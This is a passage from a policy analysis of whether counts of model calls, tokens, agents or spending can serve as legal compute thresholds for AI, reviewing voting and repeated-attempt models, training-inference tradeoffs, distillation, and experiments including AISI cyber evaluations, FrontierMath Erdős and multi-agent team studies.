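The percentages for GPT-3.5 don't carry over to better models, for which more of these questions would be easy. But any model has some questions on which its most common answer is wrong, and voting makes it worse at those. This matters for regulation because dangerous tasks are likely to lie near the limit of what a model can do, where its most common answer is least reliable.

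*More agents is all you need*, an article in The Decoder, describes a study by Tencent researchers in which performance rose with the number of agents voting, enough to bring a 13-billion-parameter model up to the level of a 70-billion-parameter one. The voting model can also explain this result, because accuracy keeps rising over many calls when few of the questions are hard. The two studies disagree about the general effect of extra calls, but a difference in their questions could produce both results.

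Chen and colleagues tried a variant in which the model reviews each answer and discards those it judges wrong. Accuracy on AVERITEC still rose and then fell as the number of calls grew, so a model that reviews its own work is a poor substitute for a perfect checker. Chen and colleagues could also predict the best number of calls from a small sample of questions. A competent developer would therefore stop near the peak, and its call count would mostly reflect its mix of easy and hard questions.

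### Chains of steps

Agents usually work through steps that depend on one another. If each step succeeds with probability r and a single failure ruins the job, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ. A 100-step chain succeeds 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold in this way lets an agent complete chains about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

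The strongest argument for counting calls is that a long successful run is good evidence of a capable system. Suppose an agent's reliability per step is either 99% or 95%, and an observer doesn't know which. A 99% agent completes a 100-step chain about 37% of the time, and a 95% agent only 0.6% of the time, so the 99% agent is about 60 times as likely to finish. A completed chain of 10 steps would be much weaker evidence, since the 99% agent finishes 90% of the time and the 95% agent 60%.

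The number of attempted steps doesn't provide this evidence. An agent that makes an undetected mistake at step 5 may continue to step 100, and one that goes in circles may run for thousands of steps. In the coding job described earlier, the team makes 400 calls whether or not the repair works. To count only successful steps, a regulator would have to check whether the work was correct, which would mean testing capability directly.

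If the agent notices its failures and repeats the failed step, less reliable agents again make more calls. A chain of 100 steps takes 100/r calls on average, where r is the probability that an attempt at a step succeeds. An agent with 99% reliability needs about 101 calls, while one with 50% reliability needs 200 for the same job.

Extra calls can still make a long chain of steps much more reliable. Suppose a model must choose between two answers at each of 100 steps and is right 90% of the time at each one. With one call per step, it completes the whole chain about 3 times in 100,000. With a majority vote of nine calls at every step, reliability per step rises to 99.91% and the whole chain succeeds 91% of the time. Here the increase to 900 calls would reflect a real increase in ability, but a better model with 99.9% reliability per step would do almost as well with 100 calls.

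A single hard step can undo most of this gain. If the model is right only 40% of the time at one of the 100 steps, nine votes reduce its chance of being right there to 27%, and the whole chain succeeds 24% of the time. With 101 votes per step, the chain takes 10,100 calls and succeeds about 2% of the time. These figures assume every step gets the same number of votes. A scaffold that detected the hard step could handle it differently, for example by calling a tool to check the result, but a regulator could not tell this from the number of calls.

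### Exchanging training for inference

The models so far assume a fixed chance of success on each call or step. Training raises that chance, so a developer can often reach the same performance either by training more or by computing more on each task. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the exchange rate from studies of several techniques, among them repeated sampling, search in board games, and chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found that the rate depends heavily on the task:

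| Kind of task | Extra inference per task | Training compute saved | A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times | about 10²⁵ |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times | about 10²⁶ |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |

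The final column applies their savings to one example. On most language tasks, the exchange would bring a model from a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations to the threshold. For programming, the increase could be much larger.

Villalobos and Atkinson also expected limits on combining techniques, because methods that exploit the same weakness overlap, though methods that work in different ways may each contribute their full saving. They estimated that the combined saving would likely be a factor of 100 to 1,000 in training compute. In the board game Hex, they found that the amount of search needed to replace training changed with skill. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, and near perfect play, no amount of training could replace search. A law that converted inference compute into training compute at one fixed rate would therefore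 be wrong for many tasks and levels of ability.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, apply these estimates to the loophole mentioned earlier, in which a developer stays below a threshold by moving compute from training to inference. They recommend converting any inference above a normal level into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model is trained with 10²⁴ operations, and they put normal inference at 10¹¹. If the developer uses 10¹⁵ instead, they treat the model as if it had been trained with 10²⁶, which is above the EU threshold. They describe the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.

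The result in this example depends heavily on the baseline. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but their baseline of 10¹¹ operations is roughly what a model with 50 billion active parameters needs for one token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would take 10¹⁴ operations, a thousand times as much. Read literally, their rule would add two orders of magnitude to the training figure of nearly any model that writes a few paragraphs. A workable version would have to define a normal request, including how many tokens the model reads and writes.

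They acknowledge two other difficulties. Heavy inference makes each use of a system more expensive, so developers may have little commercial reason to exploit the loophole. And in mathematics and programming, inference compute can replace so much training compute that regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models. If it reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, a model trained with 10²² or 10²¹ operations could match one at the EU threshold on some tasks.

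Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, makes the case with a larger jump: a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might use 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The figure comes from a rule of thumb in his earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference.

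For the example, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which is about 6 × 10²⁶ operations and rounds to 10²⁷.

This is more optimistic than the estimates in the table, where even tasks whose answers are easy to check need 100,000 times as much inference to save a factor of 1,000 in training. It also assumes that inference can be exchanged for training at the same rate over all four orders of magnitude. The sources are not independent, because Pistillo and Villalobos take their rates from the 2023 study and Ord relies on it too, along with earlier work on board games. A 2026 measurement in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* falls within the range for most language tasks, but it covers a single exchange on one science test.

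Even if Ord's rule were exact, a threshold on either compute per task or training compute alone would misclassify systems, because developers can substitute one for the other. A duty that begins at 1,000 times the normal amount of inference would apply to the model in Ord's example, which has an effective level of 26.8, but not to a model trained with 10²⁷ operations and run normally, which has an effective level of 27. A training threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover the second model but miss the first.

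The exchange matters most for people who need only a few answers. A company with millions of customers can't afford 100,000 times the normal inference on every request. But if it used that much on one request in a million, its total inference would rise by only 10%. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell cheap versions widely while they, or a few of their customers, used much stronger versions at greater cost. Ord points to a similar risk from people who steal a model to learn how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, since they may need high performance on only a handful of tasks. Compute per task is therefore a better indicator of such use than total inference, although a fixed threshold on it would also cover many harmless jobs.

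### Where the gains stop

Ord says that current methods often reach plateaus, where more inference no longer improves performance. The simpler models explain some of these plateaus. Repeated attempts can't solve problems on which p is zero, and an unreliable checker lets through wrong answers at a constant rate. Voting fails on questions to which the model usually gives the wrong answer. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* similarly says that the tradeoff between training and inference compute holds over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it.

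A system can keep making calls long after its performance has stopped improving. If performance plateaus at 100 times the normal inference, a run at 10,000 times is no more capable, though its call count is a hundred times higher. A fixed threshold above the plateau would then apply only to systems that waste compute, and a threshold below it would have to differ for every model and task.

Developers can raise the plateau. Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which could use 10,000 times as much compute on a test of abstract puzzles as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Because the models differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inference, but it suggests that newer training methods let models use much more of it. Forethought notes that going beyond a plateau takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference might be unable to use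 most of it.

These limits led Ord to soften his conclusion. In February 2025 he wrote that inference threatened to break the whole approach of training thresholds. By October he argued that regulators need not abandon them, because models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable systems will probably still use a lot of compute. In the February essay he had also objected to adding inference to the threshold. A training threshold identifies a dangerous object, but a combined threshold would depend on how the model is used, so the rule could cover a model for one customer and not for another.

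Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference, and they have good reason to do so for popular products. One method is to train a smaller model on more data than usual, which can achieve the same performance. Villalobos and Atkinson give an example in which 100 times as much training compute reduces inference compute by a factor of ten, compared with DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model whose developers had balanced size and data to make the best use of training compute. Pruning, which removes the less important parameters of a trained model, can also reduce inference compute by about a factor of ten. Either method would let a system fall below a threshold on operations per task with no loss of ability.

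### Distillation

A system may need a lot of inference only the first time it does something. With distillation, the developer runs the heavy inference once and trains a model on the resulting answers, so later users need much less inference.

Ord describes how repeating this process could keep raising a model's ability. The developer uses extra inference to get better answers than the model can give alone, trains the model to match them, and then adds extra inference to the improved model. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program, worked this way. Its search called the network thousands of times, and the program retrained the network on the results after every 25,000 games. After 40 days and 29 million games, its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) was 5,185 with search, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was still rated 3,055, which is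 professional strength.

Search still added more than 2,000 points to the finished program's rating, so distillation had not made search during play unnecessary. But the network alone could play at a professional level with one call per move. A trigger based on calls during play would have covered the program with search but not the network alone, even though the network's skill came from the searches run during its training.

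It is much less certain that language models can improve through many such rounds. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program always had a reliable signal to learn from. Ord warns that for language models the process might stall quickly, need larger models at each round, or work only in areas such as mathematics and programming. As of October 2025, he had not seen a laboratory use the process successfully for language models.

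Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a single round of distillation can reduce the compute needed for a model by up to about ten times. Part of their evidence is that some distilled models are seven to ten times smaller than their teachers, or took that much less compute, but these models may be less capable than their teachers. In the one comparison they show at equal performance, distilled models needed 60% less training compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. They also describe a developer that trains a large model, never releases it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. To close that gap, they suggest applying the duties to the smaller model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models.

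Even without distillation, a capability tends to become cheaper over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, argues that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability through inference falls rapidly. Some such declines come from cheaper chips, which would not change the number of operations a task takes, whereas better models and methods do change it.

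The model of repeated attempts shows how abrupt the change could be. Suppose a developer's AI model solves a certain kind of problem with probability p = 0.01 per call, and a checker confirms the solutions. The developer needs about a million calls to collect 10,000 correct solutions. If training on them raises p to 0.5, the average number of calls per solved problem falls from 100 to 2, and after about 10,200 problems this has saved as many calls as the developer made to collect the solutions. Under the EU's guidelines, those million calls count as training compute unless the solutions are publicly accessible. At 10,000 tokens per call, for a model with 100 billion active parameters, they use 2 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.02% of the EU threshold. After the training, customers would need 7 calls instead of 459 for a 99% chance of solving such a problem.

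## Experiments that vary the compute spent on a task

Formulas for repeated attempts and votes need success rates as inputs, which only experiments can supply. The most direct experiments keep the model fixed and vary its budget, measured in attempts, tokens or dollars. More compute usually helps, but the same increase can improve results greatly on one set of tasks and hardly at all on another.

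### Two experiments from 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had language models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults with automatic tests for each repair, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing files, so 250 attempts involved far more than 250 model calls.

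If every fault had been equally hard, coverage would have passed 99% after 27 attempts. It rose much more slowly because some faults were easy for the model and others nearly impossible. On many tasks, coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Brown and colleagues described the curves with the formula

coverage ≈ exp(a × kᵇ),

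where k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants estimated separately for each model and task. Some curves, such as one model's results on formal proofs, did not follow the formula closely.

Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, overstates what a user gets when there is no reliable way to pick out the correct answer. On a set of maths word problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When majority votes or scoring models chose the final answer, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

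In the same experiment, five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the faults for about $11 in total. One attempt per fault with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. The DeepSeek system would therefore rank highest under a trigger based on attempts but lowest under one based on spending.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how best to use a fixed amount of compute. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition maths questions, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model answered each one correctly in 2,048 samples. The model could revise one answer several times, or a second model could score the steps of many partial solutions to guide a search. Revision tended to work better on easier questions, and search or separate attempts on harder ones. By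 choosing the method to suit the difficulty, they matched the accuracy of ordinary repeated sampling with about a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute used to estimate difficulty.

When total operations were equal, the model could also beat one about 14 times larger on questions it already solved some of the time. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and more pre-training was the better use of compute. A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), describes a one-billion-parameter model that outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on a set of 500 maths questions, again with a method chosen to suit the model and the difficulty. The larger model needs about 405 times as many operations per token, so the two systems could rank in opposite orders depending on whether a trigger is set in tokens or operations.

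Both 2024 papers came out before OpenAI's o1. Snell and colleagues had to train their model specially to revise its answers and expected later models to learn this in ordinary training. Newer models do much of their revision within one long run, so separate attempts can add less. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six recent models up to 30 million tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of software faults. Dividing those tokens among ten separate attempts raised the average success rate only from 67.3% to 70.1%. Brown and colleagues' total budget grew with the number of attempts, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

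### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In their main experiment, they ran three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), using the same scaffold for all six. They also reused AISI's earlier data from two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

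The set-up combined three ways of using more compute. Token budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Whenever a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part so that it could keep working past the limit on how much text it can hold at once. It could also submit up to 999 answers in one run, unless a second model judged that it was repeating itself. The model was told whether each answer was right in half the runs, and only that the answer had been saved in the rest. Each model attempted every task five times under each of these two feedback conditions.

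The team recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first produced its best answer, then counted how many runs would have succeeded within any smaller budget, so they did not need separate runs for every budget. The results at low budgets are approximate, because a model told it had fewer tokens might have worked differently.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
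|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 advanced maths problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 86 jobs on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering problems | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
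| HealthBench | 100 hard medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 (on the benchmark's own scale) |

About 600 times the usual budget added a third of a point on HealthBench, and about 80 times the usual budget added 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The ± figures describe the spread across models, which is nearly as large as the gain on the two benchmarks with large gains.

The gains in software engineering are small partly because they are measured from the usual budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts from 1 million tokens instead. Raising the budget from there to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the software gain therefore comes at budgets that testers already use. A trigger at 10 million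 tokens would apply to routine tests on SWE-Bench Pro, where budgets run up to 16 million, but would miss every budget tested on Humanity's Last Exam.

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, but their HealthBench scores had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. But McFadyen and colleagues can't rule out that the scaffold or the automatic grading limited the HealthBench scores.

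The same number of tokens could also give quite different results. On Humanity's Last Exam, one run of 5 million tokens solved 41.7% of the questions on average, while ten runs of 500,000 tokens each solved 60.6%, counting a question as solved if any run got it right. On FrontierMath, the same split raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25.2 points when it learned whether its answers were right and 9.3 when it did not.

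Even the 9.3 points may be more than a user would get, because the team counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, whether or not the model could tell which one. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

A high token limit did not always lead to high use. Between 92% and 100% of the runs without feedback on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model was repeating itself, not because it had run out of tokens. A rule based on permitted tokens would count each of these runs as a job of 10 or 30 million tokens.

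### Older and newer models

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models mostly kept improving. On AISI's cyber tasks, the release order of ten models closely matched their ranking by success at 50 million tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.94. HealthBench was again the exception, with a correlation of 0.07.

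McFadyen and colleagues looked separately at which tasks a model could solve, how consistently it solved them and how many tokens it needed. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved them more consistently on five and needed fewer tokens on four.

A fixed threshold would go out of date as models come to need fewer tokens for the same task. On the 27 cyber tasks that every model could solve, the team's regression implies that a model from April 2026 needed about 60% fewer output tokens than one from April 2025. On the tasks that all models could solve in two other benchmarks, the newest model needed fewer tokens than the oldest, which came out ten months earlier, by about 40% in TerminalBench and 20% in SWE-Bench Pro. A threshold set in spring 2025 at the number of output tokens a cyber task then required would have had to fall by more than half within a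 year to cover the same work.

Newer models also take on harder tasks that need more tokens, so their total token use may rise even as each familiar task needs fewer of them. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Cyber tasks solved only above 10 million tokens

AISI had already found large effects in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the AI security company Irregular published in March 2026. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular raised its own to 1,000 turns. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Older models also improved, but by less.

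Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That share would be about six of the 71 tasks in the suite that McFadyen and colleagues used. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability. Overall, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used.

AISI cautions that this evidence covers only cyber tasks, that the samples are too small for precise success rates, and that the scaffold may account for some of the gain. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, suggest that large budgets may help less on some software tasks.

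An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI only about $10 on average and never more than $60. The software repair described at the start, with four agents and 400 calls, used about 50 million tokens. A trigger at 10 million tokens, low enough to cover the late successes in AISI's tests, would therefore also apply to heavy but ordinary programming work.

AISI also calculated how token budgets affect a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. When AISI described the task suite in May 2026, its longest task took experts 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is probably longer than any task the institute had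 tested.

### Long tasks under a small cap

The newest models in AISI's tests did not always need large budgets for long tasks, so a high threshold might not identify the most serious uses. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI kept its old cap of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time. Six tasks in the suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the cap, and the sixth every time without it.

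A trigger at 10 million tokens would have missed all of those successes under the cap, but would have applied to a weaker model that spent 50 million tokens on the same tasks and failed. The models' time horizons are uncertain because there were only six tasks and AISI had few human timings for them. Even if those timings were wrong, the trigger would still have missed the successes, because the models solved the tasks with a quarter of the threshold's tokens.

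Large budgets still mattered on a more complex test. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million tokens, the latest version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network was small and undefended, and the models started with access to it. A trigger at 10 million tokens would have covered all these successful attempts.

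The Last Ones takes a person less than twice as long as the longest of the six narrow tasks, but the models needed a budget at least 12 times as large. Human working time is therefore an unreliable basis for a token threshold. Across 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI did find that the fewest tokens any agent needed generally rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. However, its own examples do not fit that range. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens and an hour-long task at millions, but even an exponent of 1 would make the hour-long task need only 60 times as many tokens.

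### The Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) tested AI models on research mathematics under a spending limit. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 conjectures from the unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

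The two successful attempts in this run, both by Astra, cost less than any of the failed ones, at $218 and $247. The other 338 attempts, spread across all five models, ran to the limit without a verified proof. A trigger at $300 per task would have applied to all the failed attempts but not to the two that succeeded.

Separately, the researchers gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, it resolved five conjectures:

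| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts together cost more than $220,000, while the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. Eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions, which is consistent with diminishing returns. But this comparison can't establish how the number of solutions changes with spending, because budgets, set-ups and the number of attempts all varied. For 56 of the unsolved conjectures, 172 completed attempts produced no solution.

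Problem 74 is a better test of a threshold, because the same model disproved the same conjecture six times. The most expensive disproof cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest. A trigger at $100 would have applied to four of the six. After a first look, the researchers thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments, which may explain some of the difference in cost.

Dollars were also an inexact measure of compute. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged each attempt at the rates of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, so attempts meant to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and removed one solution, a disproof of problem 1, from the benchmark score. The tokens it used were within the budget at Sol's prices but cost $405 at Astra's, which was over the budget.

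Models used part of each budget to translate arguments into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier result on another Erdős problem whose proof ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find an argument cheaply and then run out of money while formalising it.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI does not give the costs of those proofs, so the results do not show how much of the progress came from larger budgets and how much from better models.

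### What a logarithmic curve means for a fixed threshold

A logarithmic curve has the form

success rate = a + b × log₂(tokens),

where a sets the starting level and b is the gain from each doubling. To illustrate what is at stake, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a logarithmic curve joins those two points, each doubling adds 5.4 percentage points:

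| Tokens per task | Success rate | Gain per extra million tokens since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | |
| 4 million | 10.4% | 2.7 points |
| 8 million | 15.8% | 1.3 points |
| 16 million | 21.1% | 0.7 points |
| 32 million | 26.5% | 0.3 points |

The rise from 5% to 30% could matter a great deal for safety, but there is no qualitative change at any point along the way. Each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by the same amount, so a legislator has no more reason to set a threshold at 10 million tokens than at 5 million or 20 million. The model would succeed 16.7% of the time at 9 million tokens and 18.2% at 11 million.

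A smooth curve also lets operators avoid a threshold with little loss in performance. An operator who stopped at 9.9 million tokens to escape a duty at 10 million would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point, and one who halved the budget would lose only 5.4 points. The smooth curve also gives testers a reason to report results at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, because any single budget gives an arbitrary point on the curve.

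Individual tasks can have sharper thresholds than the average over many tasks. A run either completes The Last Ones or does not, and so far only runs with large budgets have completed it. The average rises smoothly because the tasks need widely different budgets, so each increase lets models complete a few more. If AISI had chosen mostly tasks that need about 10 million tokens, the curve would have risen steeply around that budget. A regulator worried about one kind of attack could look for the budget at which models begin to succeed at it. That figure would hold only for the models tested, and AISI's results suggest that it could fall by more than half in a year.

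The evidence for logarithmic growth comes mainly from tasks that software can check, such as programming, formal proofs and attacks on test systems. Most recent results come from AISI, which deliberately used simple scaffolds, so better scaffolds could raise the curves or make them steeper. Some samples are very small, including 12 problems for FrontierMath and a single network for The Last Ones. AISI expects that gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. None of these experiments involved laboratory work, so they offer no basis for choosing a token threshold for biological risks.

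## Experiments that vary the number of agents and calls

Experiments that keep the model fixed and vary how many copies of it share a task have found both large gains and large losses in performance. Whether the task divides well explains these results better than the number of agents does. A single agent with the same total token budget as a team usually does about as well.

### Five arrangements of the same model

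*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five agent arrangements on tasks that take many steps, such as web research, office work and software repair. The first version covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. A later version covers 260, across six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The number of model calls depends on the number of agents (n), how many steps each may take (k), and the number of rounds in which the agents debate (d), consult each other (p) or work under an orchestrator (r). An orchestrator is an agent that hands out work and combines the results.

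| Arrangement | How it works | Approximate model calls | Average turns | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | k | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them | nk + 1 | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Agents read each other's work over several rounds of debate | dnk + 1 | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator assigns work and checks the results in each round | rnk + r | 27.7 | 46.3% |
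| Hybrid | An orchestrator leads, and the agents also consult each other | rnk + r + p | 44.3 | 45.2% |

The single agent could take up to 10 steps. Three debating agents had three steps in each of three rounds, so they could make up to 3 × 3 × 3 + 1 = 28 calls, including the final call. Three agents under an orchestrator had three steps in each of up to five rounds, which allowed up to 5 × 3 × 3 + 5 = 50 calls.

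The independent and decentralized teams both had three agents, yet the decentralized ones took more than twice as many turns and succeeded more often. Hybrid teams took six times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded slightly less often. (The single-agent success rate equals the mean over four of the six benchmarks, so these averages may leave out the two that Kim and colleagues added later.)

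### Whether the budgets were equal

Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of steps and the total reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per task. Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. They report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralized teams, although the two succeeded about equally often. For that to be true, the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens. By the same calculation, hybrid teams used nearly five times as many as single agents.

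The matching may have covered the agents' reasoning but not the messages between them. Either way, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of extra agents from that of extra compute. If the teams did use more compute, their average results look worse, since they gained almost nothing from it.

Workflows under the same step limits can still make different numbers of calls and use different numbers of tokens. This happened in *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), which ran seven workflows on ten benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A token budget is stricter, but it needs a rule about whose calls count. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which tests a centralized team in customer service, counts the orchestrator's planning toward the team's budget but not the calls that simulate the customer.

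### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The average change from using a team in Kim and colleagues' study was a loss of 0.3%, but this average conceals very large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team reported | Worst team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across many web pages) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
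| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

A financial question about a merger is easy to split among agents. One can read the news and regulatory reports while a second searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources one after another and covered less material.

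In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent asked to make a stone wall took three turns to look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages, although the task required few.

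The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and arrangement, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. But the gain on Finance Agent and the loss on PlanCraft are much larger, and they come from the same models in the same arrangements. A regulator who knew only that a system had four agents could not tell whether the extra agents had nearly doubled its success rate or halved it.

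### How errors spread

Independent teams did worst on five of the six benchmarks, probably because no agent checked another's work. Kim and colleagues estimated from token records how much extra work each arrangement's errors caused, compared with a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized.

Independent teams had an average failure rate of 63%, against 53% for single agents. That is a ratio of about 1.2, so the factors above do not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. Centralized teams failed at almost the same rate as single agents.

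An orchestrator reduced some kinds of error. Single agents lost track of information they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralized teams. Adding consultation between the agents caused other errors. Hybrid teams had misread messages and conflicts over who should do what in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams. Teams with the same number of agents can therefore differ in how often they make errors, depending on which agents read each other's work.

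### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their results to predict how well a given model and arrangement would perform. It explains about 37% of the variation in held-out results. A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. In the full equation, the number of agents had no clear effect of its own (p = 0.487).

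The equation does suggest that extra agents help less when one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues express the net effect of adding agents as

0.040 − 0.236 × B,

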